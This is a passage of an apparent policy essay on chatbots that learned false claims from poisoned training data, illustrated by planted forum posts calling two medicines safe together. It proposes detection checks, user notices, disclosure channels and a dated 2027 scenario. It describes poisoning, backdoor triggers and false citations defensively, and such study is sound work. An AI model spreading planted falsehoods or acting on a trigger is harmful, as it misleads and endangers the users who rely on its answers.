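The chatbot could show whether a statement came from the model's weights or from a page it had retrieved. To estimate how far an answer depends on a retrieved page, the provider could generate it several times with the page and several times without:

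dependence on the page = chance of the claim with the page − chance of the claim without it

If the chatbot calls medicines A and B safe in 90% of answers with the fake leaflet and 5% without it, the leaflet is almost certainly the cause. If the rate is 90% both ways, the claim probably comes from training. This check makes each answer several times more expensive, so a provider might use it only for health or similar subjects.

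A second check would compare each cited page with the statement it is supposed to support. It would catch a poisoned model that cites a reputable page for a claim the page does not contain. When no page supports a statement, the chatbot could say so next to it. These labels would tell the patient which statements to check, but they would not show that those statements were wrong, since a model can give a correct answer from its weights without a source. The check would also miss a false answer taken from the fake leaflet, because the leaflet would fully support it.

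### What could follow a discovery

A notice about a false answer needs to include the subject, the affected model versions and dates, and the correct information. It should also include what users can do, such as calling a pharmacist, and how sure the developer is about the cause. The developer could publish the notice in a permanent list of known problems and show it to anyone who asks about the subject. For serious risks, the developer could also contact people who received the false answer.

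Data-breach law is a reasonable model for deciding when to notify regulators and when to notify individuals. Under the EU's data protection regulation, a company normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator about a breach that may put people at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. When contacting each person would take disproportionate effort, the company can make a public announcement instead.

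The people affected by a false chatbot answer are harder to identify than those affected by a data breach. After a breach, a company can often work out whose records the intruder could reach. A chatbot gives different answers to the same question, so the developer would have to search past conversations to find who received the false one. The harm is also harder to remedy. Someone can change a stolen password in a minute, but a user warned about a false answer may already have taken the two medicines together for weeks.

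A developer could warn people about a false answer before finding the poisoned data that caused it, just as a carmaker can recall a car because its brakes fail before it knows exactly why. The car's owner needs to know only the model and year. A false answer is harder to take back than a faulty part, because people may have repeated it to relatives or copied it into a document that nobody connects with the chatbot. Removing the planted claim may also require retraining the whole model, whereas a carmaker can replace a part without rebuilding the car. The developer can block the false answer in the meantime.

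Individual notices make the most sense when an answer could lead someone to do something dangerous. A chatbot's mild preference for one car maker would belong in the public list but would not justify messaging millions of people.

### A channel for outside researchers

The state laws already require a way for people to contact the developer, but they don't require the developer to reply. All three also provide for a state channel where the public can report critical safety incidents, though a false medical claim would rarely qualify as one.

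Software companies have more experience with such reports. In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately, gives the company time to fix it (often 90 days) and then publishes. Chatbot companies could set up a similar channel, promise a reply within a few days and keep the reported version available so that both sides can test the same model. They could also permit the thousands of near-identical questions that a careful test requires, which they might otherwise treat as abuse.

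The long private period is harder to justify for chatbots. Secrecy protects users of flawed software because criminals could exploit the flaw before a fix exists. A planted false claim harms people without any further action by the attacker, and they can protect themselves as soon as they know about it. Suppose 40 people a day ask about medicines A and B and 5% of the answers are false:

extra false answers in 90 days = 40 × 5% × 90 = 180

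A software flaw is also usually easier to demonstrate than a false chatbot answer. A researcher who finds a false answer in 5% of replies has to repeat the test enough times to show that the result wasn't chance, and the company needs the same setup to confirm it.

### Objections to early and detailed notice

Telling users about poisoning could help attackers by confirming that their text got into the model or by showing which pages the developer has found. The developer therefore has good reason to withhold the poisoned text, the websites and the method of detection. This risk is a weak reason to hide the subject of a bias that appears without a trigger, because the attacker can check for the bias at any time by asking the chatbot. Publishing a backdoor's trigger would let anyone use it, so the developer should keep the trigger private until a fix is in place.

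Developers may also hesitate because they don't know the cause. Tracing an answer to the training documents behind it is unreliable, and a detection tool can raise a false alarm. Blaming an attacker too early could mean accusing innocent people or publicizing an operation that achieved nothing. But the patient needs to know that the answer was wrong, and the developer can establish that from medical sources without finding the poisoned data. The developer could state in the first notice that the cause is unknown and add it in a later one.

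Users don't read frequent warnings, and the experiments with general warnings about bias give little reason to expect that more of them would help. This is an argument against showing banners to everyone, but a much weaker objection to notifying people who received a specific false answer, because most users would never get such a notice. A developer could also set a threshold for sending notices, such as a realistic chance of physical harm, and publish how often it had sent them.

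Privacy is a harder problem, because a developer has to keep and search conversations to find past users, and a conversation about medicines can reveal an illness. Requiring companies to store chats for longer so that they can send notices might do more harm than the false answers. A rule could limit the search to chats that users have chosen to keep. The app on a user's phone could also download a list of affected subjects and compare it with the chat history stored there, so that the company wouldn't learn which users matched. People who had chosen to protect their privacy by deleting their chats or using temporary ones would get no direct notice and would have to rely on the public one.

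### The medicine example with dates

Suppose a large developer releases a new model in the EU and the US on 1 February 2027, under current laws. The developer has signed the safety chapter of the EU's code, and the model exceeds both the EU and the state thresholds. The model has learned from planted forum posts that medicines A and B are safe to take together. As before, 40 people a day ask about the pair and 5% of them get the false answer. A pharmacist reports the error on 1 June, by which time the chatbot has misinformed about 240 people.

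| Date in 2027 | What happens | What the five laws and the code require | What the proposed norms would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Release | Notice that the system is AI, summaries of training data, transparency reports | Results and limits of poisoning tests |
| 1 June | A pharmacist reports the false answer | Nothing | A reply within days, and access to the same version for testing |
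| 3 June | The developer confirms the error with search off | Perhaps updated documentation for companies that build on the model | A block on the false answer, a public notice and a warning to those companies |
| 5 June | The search of stored chats ends | Nothing | Messages to the affected users it can find |
| 8 June | The developer learns that a patient in Germany followed the advice and needed hospital treatment for bleeding | A report to the AI Office without undue delay, by 23 June under the code | An update that mentions the injury without identifying the patient |
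| 15 June | The developer finds the forum posts in its training data | Perhaps an addition to the earlier report | An update on the likely cause, without the posts or their addresses |
| 1 September | A retrained model replaces the old one | New documentation of the training data, before release | The same tests on both versions, with the results |

The table omits the state deadlines because the incident probably doesn't meet the definition in any of the three laws. If a regulator decided that planting text was an unauthorised modification of the weights, the injury would start the reporting periods on 8 June. The developer would then have to report to New York and Illinois by 11 June and to California by 23 June. If it also judged that other patients were in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it would have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as a public safety agency.

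None of those reports would reach the other people who received the false answer. A developer could meet every deadline, quietly block the answer on 3 June and leave about 240 people with advice it knew was dangerous. The notice they needed on 5 June could be three sentences long: "This chatbot may have told you that medicines A and B are safe together. Taking them together can cause dangerous bleeding. If you take both, contact a doctor or pharmacist now."
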